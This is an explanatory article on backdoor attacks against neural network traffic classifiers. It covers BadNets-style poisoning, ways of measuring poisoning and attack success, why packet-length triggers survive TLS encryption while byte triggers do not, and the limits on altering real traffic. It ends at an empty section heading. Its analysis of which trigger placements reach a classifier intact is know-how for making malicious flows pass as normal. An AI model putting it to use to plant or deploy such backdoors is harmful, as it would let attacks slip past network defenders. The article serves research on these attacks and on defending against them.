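# Backdoor triggers in network traffic classifiers: packet lengths, payload bytes and encrypted traffic

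## Encrypted-traffic classifiers and backdoor attacks

A network traffic classifier labels traffic by, for example, the application that produced it, the kind of service it carries, or whether it is malicious. Many recent classifiers are neural networks that learn these categories from labelled examples. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a classifier during training, which makes it give the attacker's chosen label to inputs that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger. The classifier still labels ordinary traffic correctly, so its owner sees nothing wrong.

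Data cross a network in packets. Each packet has headers, which carry the addresses and port numbers that direct it to the right program on the right machine, and usually a payload, which holds the application's data. Encryption scrambles the payload. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi et al., 2025) describes a packet by its size, the time it was sent and its 5-tuple (source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol). Packets that share a 5-tuple form a flow. Strictly, a flow covers only one direction, and *SoK* calls the two directions together a session, but much of the work on classifiers uses "flow" for the whole exchange between two endpoints.

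Network operators classify flows for commercial as well as technical reasons. *FastFlow* (Babaria, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mentions subscription bundles built around popular services, finding faults in video sessions, and moving video calls onto a low-latency part of a 5G network. Many internet providers also block peer-to-peer file sharing, as *Deep Packet* (Lotfollahi, Jafari Siavoshani and colleagues, 2017) points out, and the blocked applications respond by hiding their traffic inside other protocols. For security, *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (Lin, Meng and colleagues, 2025) lists intrusion detection and the identification of malware families, and names several companies that sell such analysis. The harm from a wrong label therefore ranges from a possible stutter in a video call to malware getting through.

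Older classifiers looked up the port number, but applications now share ports or choose them at random. Lotfollahi and colleagues cite estimates that ports identify only 30% to 70% of traffic. Deep packet inspection searches the payload for known strings, which encryption hides, and one security company found that 95% of network traffic was encrypted in 2024. Neural networks took over much of the classification because they can learn from what remains visible, especially the lengths, directions and timing of packets.

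### Three kinds of classifier

FS-Net, short for Flow Sequence Network, is a much-used example of a flow-based classifier, one that reads the sequence of packet lengths and ignores the contents. Chang Liu and colleagues published it in 2019. *TrojanFlow*, a 2022 paper on attacking traffic classifiers, gives its input as a list of 256 packet lengths, with zeros filling out shorter flows. An embedding layer turns each length into a vector of learned numbers. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network, then takes in the vectors one at a time and updates an internal state after each, so that the result depends on the order of the packets as well as on their sizes. According to *Confidence Driven Classification of Application Types in the Presence of Background Network* (2025), a second GRU, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original sequence, and a final layer combines the outputs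 of both GRUs into a score for each application. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

FS-Net is trained with a classification loss, which penalises wrong labels, and a reconstruction loss, which penalises badly rebuilt sequences and so helps prevent the network from discarding detail early on. *Magnifier* (2024) reports a true positive rate of 0.99 for FS-Net on flows from 18 popular applications.

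Deep Packet is a payload-based classifier that reads raw byte values, encrypted or not, and labels one packet at a time. Lotfollahi and colleagues keep the IP header and the first 1,480 bytes after it, which gives a vector of 1,500 values. They pad short packets with zeros and divide every byte by 255, so that each value lies between 0 and 1. They also blank out the IP addresses, because each application in their data had its own addresses and the network could have learned those instead of the traffic. A one-dimensional convolutional network slides small learned filters, four or five values wide, along the vector, and each filter responds to a particular arrangement of neighbouring bytes. The network has two of these convolutional layers, followed by a pooling layer and three fully connected layers, and outputs a probability for each class. The model reached an F1 score of 0.98 over 17 applications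 and 0.93 over 12 types of traffic. F1 combines precision, the share of packets assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall, the share of a class's packets that the model labels correctly.

The data came from ISCXVPN2016, a public collection of traffic from applications such as Skype, Netflix and BitTorrent, with and without a virtual private network (VPN). It is now a standard dataset for testing classifiers and attacks on them, although Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 98.9% of its traffic was unencrypted.

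*ET-BERT* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) handles bytes much as a language model handles words. It removes the addresses and ports, groups neighbouring packets that travel in the same direction into bursts, and writes each burst as a string of tokens. Each token stands for two adjacent bytes, so the vocabulary has 65,536 entries plus a few special markers. The network is a 12-layer Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and takes up to 512 tokens at once.

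Its training has two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training uses about 30 GB of unlabelled traffic and two tasks. In one, 15% of the tokens are picked and most of those are masked, and the network predicts the originals from the surrounding tokens. In the other, the network decides whether two half-bursts belong together, as half of the pairs do. Fine-tuning then adapts the whole network to a user's task with a modest number of labelled examples, each either a single packet or a flow represented by five consecutive packets. Lin and colleagues found that skipping pre-training lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.56 in a test with at most 100 labelled packets per class. A user with few labels therefore has good reason to start from a traffic model that someone else has pre-trained.

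Lin and colleagues also compared the three models on the service types in ISCXVPN2016 and on their own captures of 120 applications using TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol that secures most web traffic.

| Model | Input | Unit it labels | F1 on ISCXVPN2016 services | F1 on TLS 1.3 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-Net | Packet lengths | Flow | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Deep Packet | 1,500 byte values | Packet | 0.93 | 0.40 |
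| ET-BERT (packet version) | Byte tokens | Packet | 0.99 | 0.97 |

ET-BERT's lead is unsurprising because its developers ran the comparison. The other two classifiers' results are more interesting because their ranking reversed. The one that reads bytes did better than the one that reads packet lengths on the older, mostly unencrypted data, but much worse on traffic with modern encryption.

ET-BERT has also done worse in newer tests. In *UDFS*, Xian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained several models to recognise 20 websites and then tested them on traffic from a different period. ET-BERT's F1 fell from 95% to 43%, while FS-Net's fell only from 92% to 91%. Packet lengths have limits too. On ten GitHub repositories with very similar traffic, FS-Net scored only 14%, even when the training and test traffic came from the same period.

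FastFlow, built by Babaria and colleagues, illustrates current practice with length-based models. It uses packet sizes, directions and the gaps between packets, together with totals per time slot, which are less affected by missing or duplicated packets. The classifier is a long short-term memory (LSTM) recurrent network. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, to label a flow once it has processed enough packets, and it can also label a flow "unknown". Over one week on a campus network, it classified more than 22.9 million flows. It needed 8.37 packets and half a second on average, and identified the application type with over 91% accuracy, measured against a commercial product's labels. An attacker can influence such a model only through the first few packets of a flow, far fewer than FS-Net's 256. Lengths are also still used alongside bytes. *When Handshakes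 Go Dark* (November 2026) combines a byte-based representation of each packet with the packet's length, which is given a sign to show direction.

### How a backdoor works

Attacks on what a network defence learns predate deep learning. Attackers could make Polygraph, a virus detection system, miss attacks, and could make Autograph, which learns attack signatures from live traffic, block harmless traffic. Such damage tends to show up in ordinary use, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

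Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave one of the earliest demonstrations of a backdoor attack on a neural network in *BadNets*, using a classifier of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images, added a single bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a false label, such as 5 for an image of a 1. Then they trained the network on the originals and the copies together. They repeated the attack for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. On unmarked images, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the copies. On marked images, the network gave the false label more than 99.9% of the time.

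The same method worked on photographs of American road signs. The trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network misclassified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

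A single network can hold both the ordinary rule and the hidden one. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects only the trigger, with a last layer that lets the trigger detector override the classifier. An attacker usually cannot add a second network because the user has fixed the design, but training can find weights that make one network do both jobs. The digit classifier had developed filters in its first layer that responded to the trigger, while in the road-sign network the neurons that responded to it were in the last convolutional layer.

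In general form, let $f_\theta$ be a classifier with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be a loss that grows as the classifier's answer departs from the label. Honest training uses clean pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct class. The attacker adds poisoned pairs $(x + t, y_t)$, where $t$ is the trigger and $y_t$ the target class, the class that triggered inputs are to receive. Training then looks for the parameters that minimise

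$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+t),\, y_t\big)$$

The clean sum is low when the classifier behaves normally. The poisoned inputs come from many different classes and share little except the trigger, so the easiest way to reduce the second sum is to make the trigger determine the output. The two sums hardly conflict as long as the trigger is rare in clean data. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used was always dark in the original digits.

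The plus sign stands for whatever operation inserts the trigger. For a flow-based classifier, this can mean adding bytes to lengthen certain packets, and for a payload-based classifier it means changing byte values. In a variant called clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters training samples but leaves their labels correct. An attacker who wants to evade intrusion detection would choose "normal traffic" as the target class, so that any attack carrying the trigger is classified as normal. These attacks require some control over the training data or the finished model.

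### Measuring a backdoor

Suppose an operator trains a classifier on 10,000 labelled flows. An attacker has added a trigger to 500 of them, all from classes other than video streaming, and has relabelled those 500 as video streaming, the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered:

$$\frac{500}{10{,}000} = 5\%$$

The operator tests the model on 2,000 untouched flows, and it labels 1,940 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 97%. If the same model trained without the tampering would have got 1,950 right, or 97.5%, the backdoor has lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point. The operator cannot notice this drop without the untampered model for comparison.

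The attacker now adds the trigger to 1,000 new flows from the other classes, and the model labels 920 of them as video streaming. The attack success rate, the share of triggered samples that the model puts in the target class, is 92%. Genuine video flows must be excluded because the model would label most of them as video streaming anyway, which would inflate the rate. A model without the backdoor would also mislabel some flows as video streaming. If it mislabelled 30 of the same 1,000, the backdoor would account for 89 of the 92 percentage points.

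Published poisoning rates can be hard to compare because attackers poison data in different ways. Gu and colleagues add marked copies to the training set, so copies equal to 10% of the original data make up one eleventh of the enlarged set. *TrojanFlow* reports poisoning 20% of the samples outside the target class, or 12 in each training batch of 64, which is just under 19% of the batch.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

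An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that an untampered model gets it wrong. It exploits a weakness the model already has. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness during training and can choose what triggers it.

Testing an honestly trained model on the same altered inputs separates the effect of the backdoor training from the effect of the alteration itself. Gu and colleagues reported this comparison for a version of the road-sign attack in which the yellow square was meant to cause any wrong label. The square reduced the honestly trained network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%, and nearly all of that drop came from its training.

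For an attacker, choosing between a backdoor and an adversarial example is largely a matter of when to do the work. An adversarial example needs no access to training, but *TrojanFlow* argues that it suits network traffic poorly. The attacker has to search for a new alteration for every input, by repeated calculation on the target model, and the result must still be valid traffic. Making the model predict a particular class is also harder than causing any error. The alteration is fragile too, because the operator may capture any part of a flow and miss some of the pattern. These arguments come from a paper that proposes a backdoor, and some of them also apply to backdoors, whose triggers must leave the traffic valid and survive partial capture. The backdoor's advantage is that the model has been trained to respond to its trigger.

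Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are solved. A neural network is meant to recognise particular features of an input and treat that input differently, so a defence cannot simply block this behaviour.

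## What encryption leaves visible

A trigger works only if it reaches the classifier in the same form as in training. Encryption keeps the length of a message almost exactly but destroys every pattern in its bytes, so triggers made of packet lengths survive encryption much better than triggers made of byte values.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that matters most here. Version 1.3 dates from 2018, and a revised standard replaced the original in July 2026, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026). A TLS connection opens with a handshake. The client sends a Client Hello, which lists the ciphers it supports and usually names the server it wants, and the server replies with a Server Hello. Both messages travel in cleartext, and TLS 1.3 encrypts nearly everything after them. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello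 (ECH), also hides the sensitive part of the client's message, including the server's name.

Even with ECH and encrypted name look-ups, a passive observer can still see the general protocol headers and the order, direction and time of each packet, as *ProtoTab* (2026) points out. That is enough for much of the classification operators want. In *Fast Real-World Classification of ECH-Enabled Applications*, Kahana, Stein and Glickman used only information that ECH leaves visible, chiefly the size, direction and arrival time of each packet. They studied 136 million connections from a large mobile network, using at most 50 packets or one second of each connection, and found that as few as ten packets could be enough. Server addresses alone would not have been enough, because only about 10% of connections went to an address used by a single application, even though about 91% of the addresses in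 the training data were of that kind.

### Why lengths survive

TLS sends data in units called records. To build one, the sender takes a piece of application data, at most 16,384 bytes, and appends one byte that gives the type of content. It may then add padding, which is a run of zeros. The cipher encrypts all of this without changing its length and produces a 16-byte authentication tag, the check value that lets the receiver reject data altered in transit. A 5-byte header goes in front, in cleartext. For $n$ bytes of data and $p$ bytes of padding, the length of the record is

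$$L = 5 + (n + 1 + p) + 16 = n + p + 22$$

Without padding, 100 bytes of data make a record of 122 bytes, and 107 bytes make one of 129. The 7-byte difference stays the same regardless of the key or the content of the data. The header also gives the length of the rest of the record, 117 bytes for the shorter one. An observer can subtract 17 from that number to get the length of the original data.

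Flow-based classifiers usually work from packets rather than records. If the 122-byte record travels alone, a 20-byte TCP header and a 20-byte IP header bring the packet to 162 bytes. The longer record makes a 169-byte packet. Larger messages need several packets, because on a typical link each packet has room for only 1,460 bytes of the TCP stream. For example, 4,000 bytes of data make a 4,022-byte record, which fills two packets and puts 1,102 bytes in a third. Adding seven bytes lengthens only the third packet. Adding 400 bytes would fill the third packet and put 42 bytes in a fourth, moving every later packet length one place along in the sequence that the classifier receives.

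A length trigger does not require a weakness in the encryption. Someone who controls a program at either end can make it send a slightly longer message, and the TLS software builds a valid record around it. A device in the middle of the network cannot lengthen a record, because the authentication tag would no longer match. But it can redistribute the same bytes over packets of other sizes, because TCP treats a connection as one continuous stream, which the receiver reassembles before TLS checks any record.

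### What blurs lengths

TLS lets senders hide differences in message length by adding padding. If a sender pads the data and type byte up to 128 bytes, messages of 100 and 107 bytes both become records of 149 bytes. The standard leaves the amount to the sender. GnuTLS, a TLS library, lets an application choose the padding for each message, though according to its manual, processing time can still reveal the length. The TLS code in the Linux kernel did not support padding in March 2026, when Mallawa (2026), in *net/tls_sw*, proposed adding a random amount to each record. Random padding makes a 7-byte difference harder to see in any one packet, but the difference remains in the average.

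Some older ciphers obscured exact message lengths as a side effect. CBC mode, which earlier versions of TLS allowed, encrypts data in 16-byte blocks and pads the last one. With a commonly used 20-byte check value, messages of 100 and 107 bytes both come to 128 bytes before encryption. TLS 1.3 dropped such ciphers, so in this respect length triggers survive better under the newer protocol.

A virtual private network puts each packet inside another encrypted packet. This often adds a constant number of bytes, which leaves a difference of 7 bytes intact, although a tunnel that rounds sizes up can erase it. A bigger problem for the attacker is that packets from every application on the machine share the tunnel's outer addresses and ports. A classifier therefore treats them as one flow, and a trigger meant for consecutive packets may arrive with other packets in between. Tor, an anonymity network,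 goes further by carrying data in cells of fixed size. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, found that Tor traffic also limited what their byte-based models could learn.

Some network equipment merges small packets or splits large ones. This changes the packet lengths but not the data or the record lengths, so a classifier that reads packet lengths may no longer find the trigger pattern. Only equipment that the traffic passes through before the classifier captures it can have this effect.

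A proxy that decrypts traffic and encrypts it again, which some companies use to inspect employees' connections, causes the most thorough disturbance. It ends the first TLS connection and opens another with its own handshake, keys and records. The original lengths can reappear on the far side if the proxy passes the data on in the same portions, but they will not if it collects the data first or changes the request.

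### Why byte patterns do not survive

Suppose an attacker plants a fixed sequence of bytes in the data that an application sends. The main TLS 1.3 ciphers, AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, turn a secret key into a keystream, a sequence of random-looking bits as long as the message. They then combine the two by exclusive or, written $\oplus$, which flips a bit of the message wherever the keystream has a 1:

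$$C = P \oplus K$$

Here $P$ is the plaintext, $K$ the keystream and $C$ the ciphertext. The two sides agree on new keys for each connection, and the cipher also uses the record's number, so every record has its own keystream. If the planted byte is 01000001 and the keystream has 10110110 at that position, an observer sees 11110111. In the next session the keystream might have 00101100 there, and the observer would see the same planted byte as 01101101.

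Both results look like random bytes to anyone without the key. A particular four-byte pattern appears at a given position in random data about once in 4.3 billion attempts. If training samples all contain the same pattern before encryption, those bytes therefore have nothing in common afterwards, and the classifier can't learn to associate them with the target class.

An attacker might instead write the pattern directly over the ciphertext. A payload-based classifier could certainly learn to recognise it there. The obstacle is the authentication tag, which the sender calculates from the secret key $k$, the record's number $N$, its header $H$ and the ciphertext:

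$$T = \mathrm{MAC}_k(N, H, C)$$

The receiver checks the message authentication code (MAC), or tag, before it accepts any of the data. If even one bit of the ciphertext $C$ has changed, the tag almost certainly will not match, and an attacker without the key cannot calculate a new one. TLS requires the receiver to close the connection when the check fails. A monitoring system that copies packets as they pass might still read the trigger and give the wrong label, but the data never reach the waiting program, so changing the ciphertext does not help an attacker get commands to malware past a detector.

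In practice, a byte trigger on TLS traffic must either sit in a field that stays in cleartext or be stripped out by a cooperating receiver before decryption. Cooperation is plausible when the attacker runs both ends, such as an infected computer and the server that controls it, but not when the server belongs to someone else.

Some cleartext fields are easier to tamper with than others. In a record header, only the length can vary, because the type and version are constant for encrypted data and the tag covers the whole header. The Hello messages offer more room for changes, but only the program that sends them can safely alter them. Both sides derive their keys from the text of the handshake, so a change in transit would leave them with different keys. TLS does not protect the IP and TCP headers, but routers and address translators rewrite parts of them, and designers of classifiers often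 discard them. ET-BERT, for instance, drops the whole IP header, so a trigger there would never reach the model.

| Where the trigger sits | Who can put it there | What the classifier sees | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the application data | Program at either end | The added length, to the byte | Padding, mixing in a tunnel, some proxies |
| Division of the stream into packets | Either end, or a device on the route | The altered packet lengths | Equipment that merges or splits packets |
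| Content of the application data | Program at either end | Different random-looking bytes each time | Encryption itself |
| Ciphertext, overwritten after encryption | Anyone on the route | The fixed pattern | Receiver closes the connection, unless it strips the pattern first |
| Client Hello or Server Hello | The program sending that message | The fixed pattern, except in parts that ECH hides | A decrypting proxy |
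| IP and TCP headers | Either end, or a device on the route | The fixed pattern, if the classifier keeps that field | Routers, address translators, the classifier's own preprocessing |

QUIC, a newer protocol that many web services use in place of TCP, leaves less data unencrypted. Kahana and colleagues list four unencrypted bits in the first byte of a QUIC packet, and their classifier used only one of them.

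### What byte-reading classifiers learn

If ciphertext looks random, the high scores of payload-based classifiers on supposedly encrypted traffic need another explanation. Wickramasinghe and colleagues looked for one in the data and the models. They reviewed classifiers that work from raw traffic and concluded that most of the developers had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic because they relied on datasets from before 2018.

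They searched every session in each public dataset for TLS, its UDP version DTLS, and QUIC. They found none of the three in 98.9% of sessions in ISCXVPN2016, 94.7% in USTC-TFC2016, a malware dataset, 89.3% in ISCXTor2016, and 69.7% in a collection of mobile app traffic. Only CSTNET-TLS 1.3, which ET-BERT's developers captured in 2021, was fully encrypted. Many of the encrypted sessions in the older datasets used now-obsolete ciphers, such as RC4 and 3DES.

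The 98.9% figure probably overstates the share of plaintext, because the search would count a session as unencrypted even if a VPN protocol or an application's own encryption protected it. It is also a share of sessions, and a few long sessions can contain a large part of the packets. Still, when Liu and colleagues filtered plaintext out of this dataset, its VPN portion had only 966 independent flows left, and they tested on single packets there instead. *FlowCLIP* (2026) warns that a model trained on payload bytes from such data may learn signals that encrypted traffic does not contain.

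Wickramasinghe and colleagues built a replacement called CipherSpectrum. Between January and March 2024, automated copies of Firefox and Chromium loaded 660 web pages 100 times with each of the three main TLS 1.3 cipher suites. The dataset covers 40 web domains, with 1,000 sessions per domain and suite, for a total of 120,000. Because the suites are equally represented, researchers can test whether any one of them leaks patterns. However, scripts on a single university network generated all the traffic, so it is less varied than what an operator would see.

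Their 348 experiments used feature occlusion: they hid part of the input, retrained the classifier on the rest, and measured how much accuracy it lost. The classifiers were ET-BERT and YaTC, a Transformer that arranges the bytes of a flow in a grid with separate rows for each packet. Each distinguished ten classes from CipherSpectrum or ten from CSTNET-TLS 1.3, so guessing would score about 0.10. The researchers also varied the unit of classification (packet, burst, flow or session) and how they selected bytes from it, which gave 12 designs per dataset.

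Identifying fields mattered most to accuracy. Randomising the hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports cut ET-BERT's average accuracy from 0.96 with all data visible to 0.51, and YaTC's from 0.90 to 0.62. Deep Packet had blanked out the IP addresses so that classifiers could not rely on them.

Other header fields can identify the session. TCP gives each connection a random starting number and counts up from there as data flow, so the leading digits stay much the same throughout the connection. If some packets of a connection are in the training set and others in the test set, a model can match them by these digits without learning anything about the application. Timestamps in the TCP header have a similar effect. When Wickramasinghe and colleagues randomised all such shortcuts, ET-BERT's score fell from 0.91 with its original preprocessing to 0.59, and YaTC's fell from 0.93 to 0.68.

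The payload tests are the most relevant to byte triggers. The researchers first blanked everything except the ciphertext. Then they replaced every encrypted byte with the same value, which left only the ciphertext's length. Finally, they replaced the ciphertext with random bytes unrelated to the class.

| Input | ET-BERT accuracy | YaTC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and payload, identifying fields randomised | 0.63 | 0.60 |
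| Headers only, identifying fields randomised | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Ciphertext only | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Ciphertext replaced by one constant value | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Ciphertext replaced by random bytes | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Neither model did better with real ciphertext than with random bytes. ET-BERT's accuracy stayed close to chance throughout. YaTC did better because its grid preserves the boundaries between packets, so the filler after a short payload shows where the payload ended. Its accuracy improved when constant values replaced the ciphertext, which made the ends easier to find. When the researchers then cut its input by a quarter and by half, its accuracy fell from 0.39 to 0.35 and 0.31. A classifier that reads bytes can therefore pick up lengths too, and a change in packet length might affect a model like YaTC even though it wasn't designed to read lengths.

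Two models and ten classes are a narrow base, but an earlier study of a different network points the same way. Garcia, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Per-packet Encrypted Network Traffic Classification*, examined a reimplementation of Deep Packet in 2022. They calculated how strongly each input byte affected the score of the chosen class:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(X_0) = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial X}\right|_{X = X_0}$$

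$S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, and $X_0$ is the packet being examined. The strongest effects in the examined flows were in the headers. In one email packet that the network labelled as file transfer with 99% confidence, the effects were strongest at the position of the IP address, which preprocessing had already set to zero.

Garcia and colleagues then retrained the network on the first 60 bytes of each packet instead of 1,500. Average F1 rose slightly, by a factor of 1.02 for traffic types and 1.04 for applications, and the network shrank to less than a tenth of its size. IP and TCP headers without options take up only 40 bytes, so the 60 bytes include some payload. But at least 1,440 of the bytes that Deep Packet reads added nothing useful on this dataset.

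### The dispute over patterns in ciphertext

Many developers of payload-based classifiers have argued that encrypted data is less random in practice than in theory, and that a neural network can exploit the difference. Lin and colleagues attribute ET-BERT's results to the "imperfect randomness" of ciphers. They ran 15 statistical tests on the output of five ciphers, took a p-value of 1 to mean perfect randomness, and concluded that none of the five achieved it.

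Lin and colleagues' own p-values are what one would expect from ciphers without any detectable pattern, so that reading of them is wrong. A p-value is the probability that truly random data would look at least as irregular as the data under test. For truly random data, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a result of 0.3 or 0.6 is no sign of a flaw. Only very small values are suspicious, and a few of those will occur by chance. If every cipher is perfect, about 3.75 of the 75 reported values should fall below 0.05, and four do. None of the four belongs to AES-GCM, whose lowest value is 0.0519.

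Lin and colleagues' other evidence is that ET-BERT scored highest, with F1 above 0.99, on datasets that include the weak ciphers RC4 and 3DES. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found little TLS in those same VPN, Tor and malware datasets. Plaintext is a simpler explanation for the scores than a statistical attack on a cipher, and Lin and colleagues themselves noticed unencrypted application data in the malware set.

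ET-BERT's F1 of 0.97 on CSTNET-TLS 1.3 is harder to dismiss, since that dataset really is encrypted. But the score seems to depend on how researchers divide the data. When Liu and colleagues kept all packets of a flow on the same side of the split between training and testing, and hid the addresses and ports, ET-BERT's F1 on flows was 0.60. Restoring the hidden fields raised it to 0.85. *ProtoTab* cites reassessments in which similar controls lowered the accuracy of typical models by more than 20 percentage points.

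Liu and colleagues also measured directly how far one byte helps to predict another. Among all pairs of bytes that stand $k$ positions apart, let $q_{ab}$ be the share in which the first byte has value $a$ and the second has value $b$. Let $r_a$ be the share with $a$ first, whatever comes second, and $s_b$ the share with $b$ second, whatever comes first. The mutual information at distance $k$ is

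$$I_k = \sum_{a=0}^{255}\sum_{b=0}^{255} q_{ab}\,\big(\log_2 q_{ab} - \log_2 r_a - \log_2 s_b\big)$$

This measure is zero when the two bytes are independent and grows the more one byte helps predict the other. In ciphertext it stayed close to zero at every distance measured. In the cleartext parts of the payload, such as record headers and handshake messages, it was much higher, especially between neighbouring bytes. The measure covers only pairs of bytes, so it could miss a more complicated pattern. Replacing ciphertext with random bytes, as Wickramasinghe and colleagues did, is not limited to pairs, but it can reveal only patterns that the tested models can use.

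Liu and colleagues also tested which packets held the useful payload bytes. They trained their own classifier, AlignTraffic, on the first five packets of each flow in CSTNET-TLS 1.3. That dataset leaves out the Client Hello, so the first packet usually contains the Server Hello, and the other four are mostly ciphertext. Accuracy was 90.35% on the original traffic and barely changed, to 89.04%, when the payload bytes of the last four packets were shuffled. Shuffling only the first packet's payload lowered it to 61.14%, close to the 60.63% that resulted from replacing all five payloads with random bytes. Nearly all the useful payload information was therefore in the first packet, where the handshake was readable. The accuracy of about 60% that remained without it presumably came from packet sizes and the header fields still visible.

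The evidence is now heavily against learnable patterns in modern ciphertext, and *When Handshakes Go Dark* likewise treats the link between visible bytes and applications as weakening as protocols encrypt more. Payload-based classifiers can still be vulnerable to byte triggers. A model that finds nothing useful in random bytes can learn a constant pattern that an attacker has written over them in the training data, because the pattern stands out from the random bytes. The receiver protects the ciphertext from such changes by checking its authentication tag, but an experiment that edits stored packets and feeds them straight to a classifier skips this check. A high attack success rate on ISCXVPN2016 also does not establish that byte triggers would work on encrypted traffic in transit, since many of the payloads in that dataset may have been readable, and open to alteration, from the start.

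## Adapting image triggers to network traffic

An attacker can set any pixel in a photograph to any value from 0 to 255 and still have a photograph, so Gu and colleagues could use a bright pixel or a yellow square as a trigger. Altered network traffic must still work, which rules out most such changes, and the remaining changes may not reach the classifier intact.

### What an attacker can change

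Ning, Xin and Wu, in *TrojanFlow*, set out the limits for packet lengths. A packet must keep a valid structure, or the network will not deliver it. Its length can grow only to the maximum for the link, which was 1,514 bytes in their experiments, and it should not shrink, because that would mean dropping data. The extra bytes must be few enough not to disturb applications such as voice calls, and the receiver must be able to strip them out. If $x_i$ is the length of packet $i$ and the attacker adds $m_i$ bytes, the new length is

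$$\hat{x}_i = \min(x_i + m_i,\ 1514), \qquad m_i \ge 0$$

An attacker can add up to 1,414 bytes to a 100-byte packet but none to a full 1,514-byte packet. Attackers therefore have the least freedom in downloads and video streams, which consist largely of full packets. A sender could split a full packet in two, but that would move every later length one position along in the sequence.

The victim also chooses which part of the traffic to classify, and a monitoring system may start capturing a flow at any point, so the trigger may fall outside the captured part. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem with road signs because their dataset marked the position of each sign. They could put the yellow square on the sign and scale it to fit, so a classifier that detected the sign would also process the square. The important part of a flow has no comparable marking.

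In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) assume an even more limited attacker, who can add new connections but cannot change or remove existing ones. The classifiers they attack read statistics about groups of connections, such as the number that use each protocol and the total bytes and packets. These values depend on one another. For example, a protocol normally uses particular ports, and more packets usually mean more bytes. Some fields are categories, such as TCP or UDP, so an attacker cannot increase them slightly the way one can brighten a pixel.

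### Problem space and feature space

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs or captured flows, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model receives. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object into its list of numbers. For FS-Net, it turns a flow into 256 packet lengths.

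Attackers would like to work in feature space, where they can calculate which change affects the model most, but they have to send real packets. Finding packets that produce the desired feature values is called the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it may have many solutions or none. Suppose a classifier receives the number of packets in a flow and their total size. If each packet is limited to 1,514 bytes, no flow can have 3 packets and a total size of 10,000 bytes, because three full packets contain only 4,542 bytes.

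Pierazzi and colleagues give four constraints on changes to a real object. For traffic, the attacker must be able to make the change, the traffic must still serve its purpose, it should look normal to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any processing before the model. Their paper covers attacks on untampered models, but a backdoor trigger has to meet the same constraints. A backdoor attacker has more choice, because they can pick a convenient trigger and then train the model to respond to it.

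Changes to real objects often have unplanned consequences, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Let $z$ be a flow with features $x$, and let $T(z)$ be the altered flow. If $\delta$ is the intended change in the features and $\eta$ the side effects, the model receives

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

$\eta$ is zero if the bytes added to a packet fit inside it, but if they overflow into a new packet, $\eta$ includes the resulting shift in later packet lengths.

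Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack with real objects is possible only if a feature-space attack exists. A feature-space attack is also sufficient if the attacker can reproduce every permitted feature change exactly in a real object. Images meet this condition because an attacker can change each pixel independently. Packet lengths come fairly close, since a sender can usually decide how many bytes to add to each packet. Summary statistics are much further from it, because one extra packet changes the count, the total size and the average together. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) uses this analysis to explain why success rates measured in feature space overestimate what attackers can achieve with real traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that, even for attacks that alter packets, there is a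 lack of tests to check whether the malicious traffic still works.

One way to avoid the inverse problem is to start from a change that is easy to make. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) used the time-to-live (TTL) field, a number in the IP header that each router lowers by one so that packets cannot circulate forever. The trigger raised or lowered the TTL of a flow's first packet by one. This made the standard deviation of the flow's TTL non-zero, and the backdoored models learned to treat such flows as harmless. The trigger was almost as distinctive as a bright pixel in an image corner that is always dark, because only 965 flows in one dataset and 7 in another already had a non-zero standard deviation.

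Severi and colleagues started in feature space instead. They chose the eight features with the most influence on the classifier and calculated ideal trigger values for them. They then found the existing data point closest to those values, looked for the run of consecutive real connections that came closest to reproducing it, and used those connections as the trigger. Both matches are approximate, so the real trigger can differ from the ideal one.

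### Two image triggers on traffic

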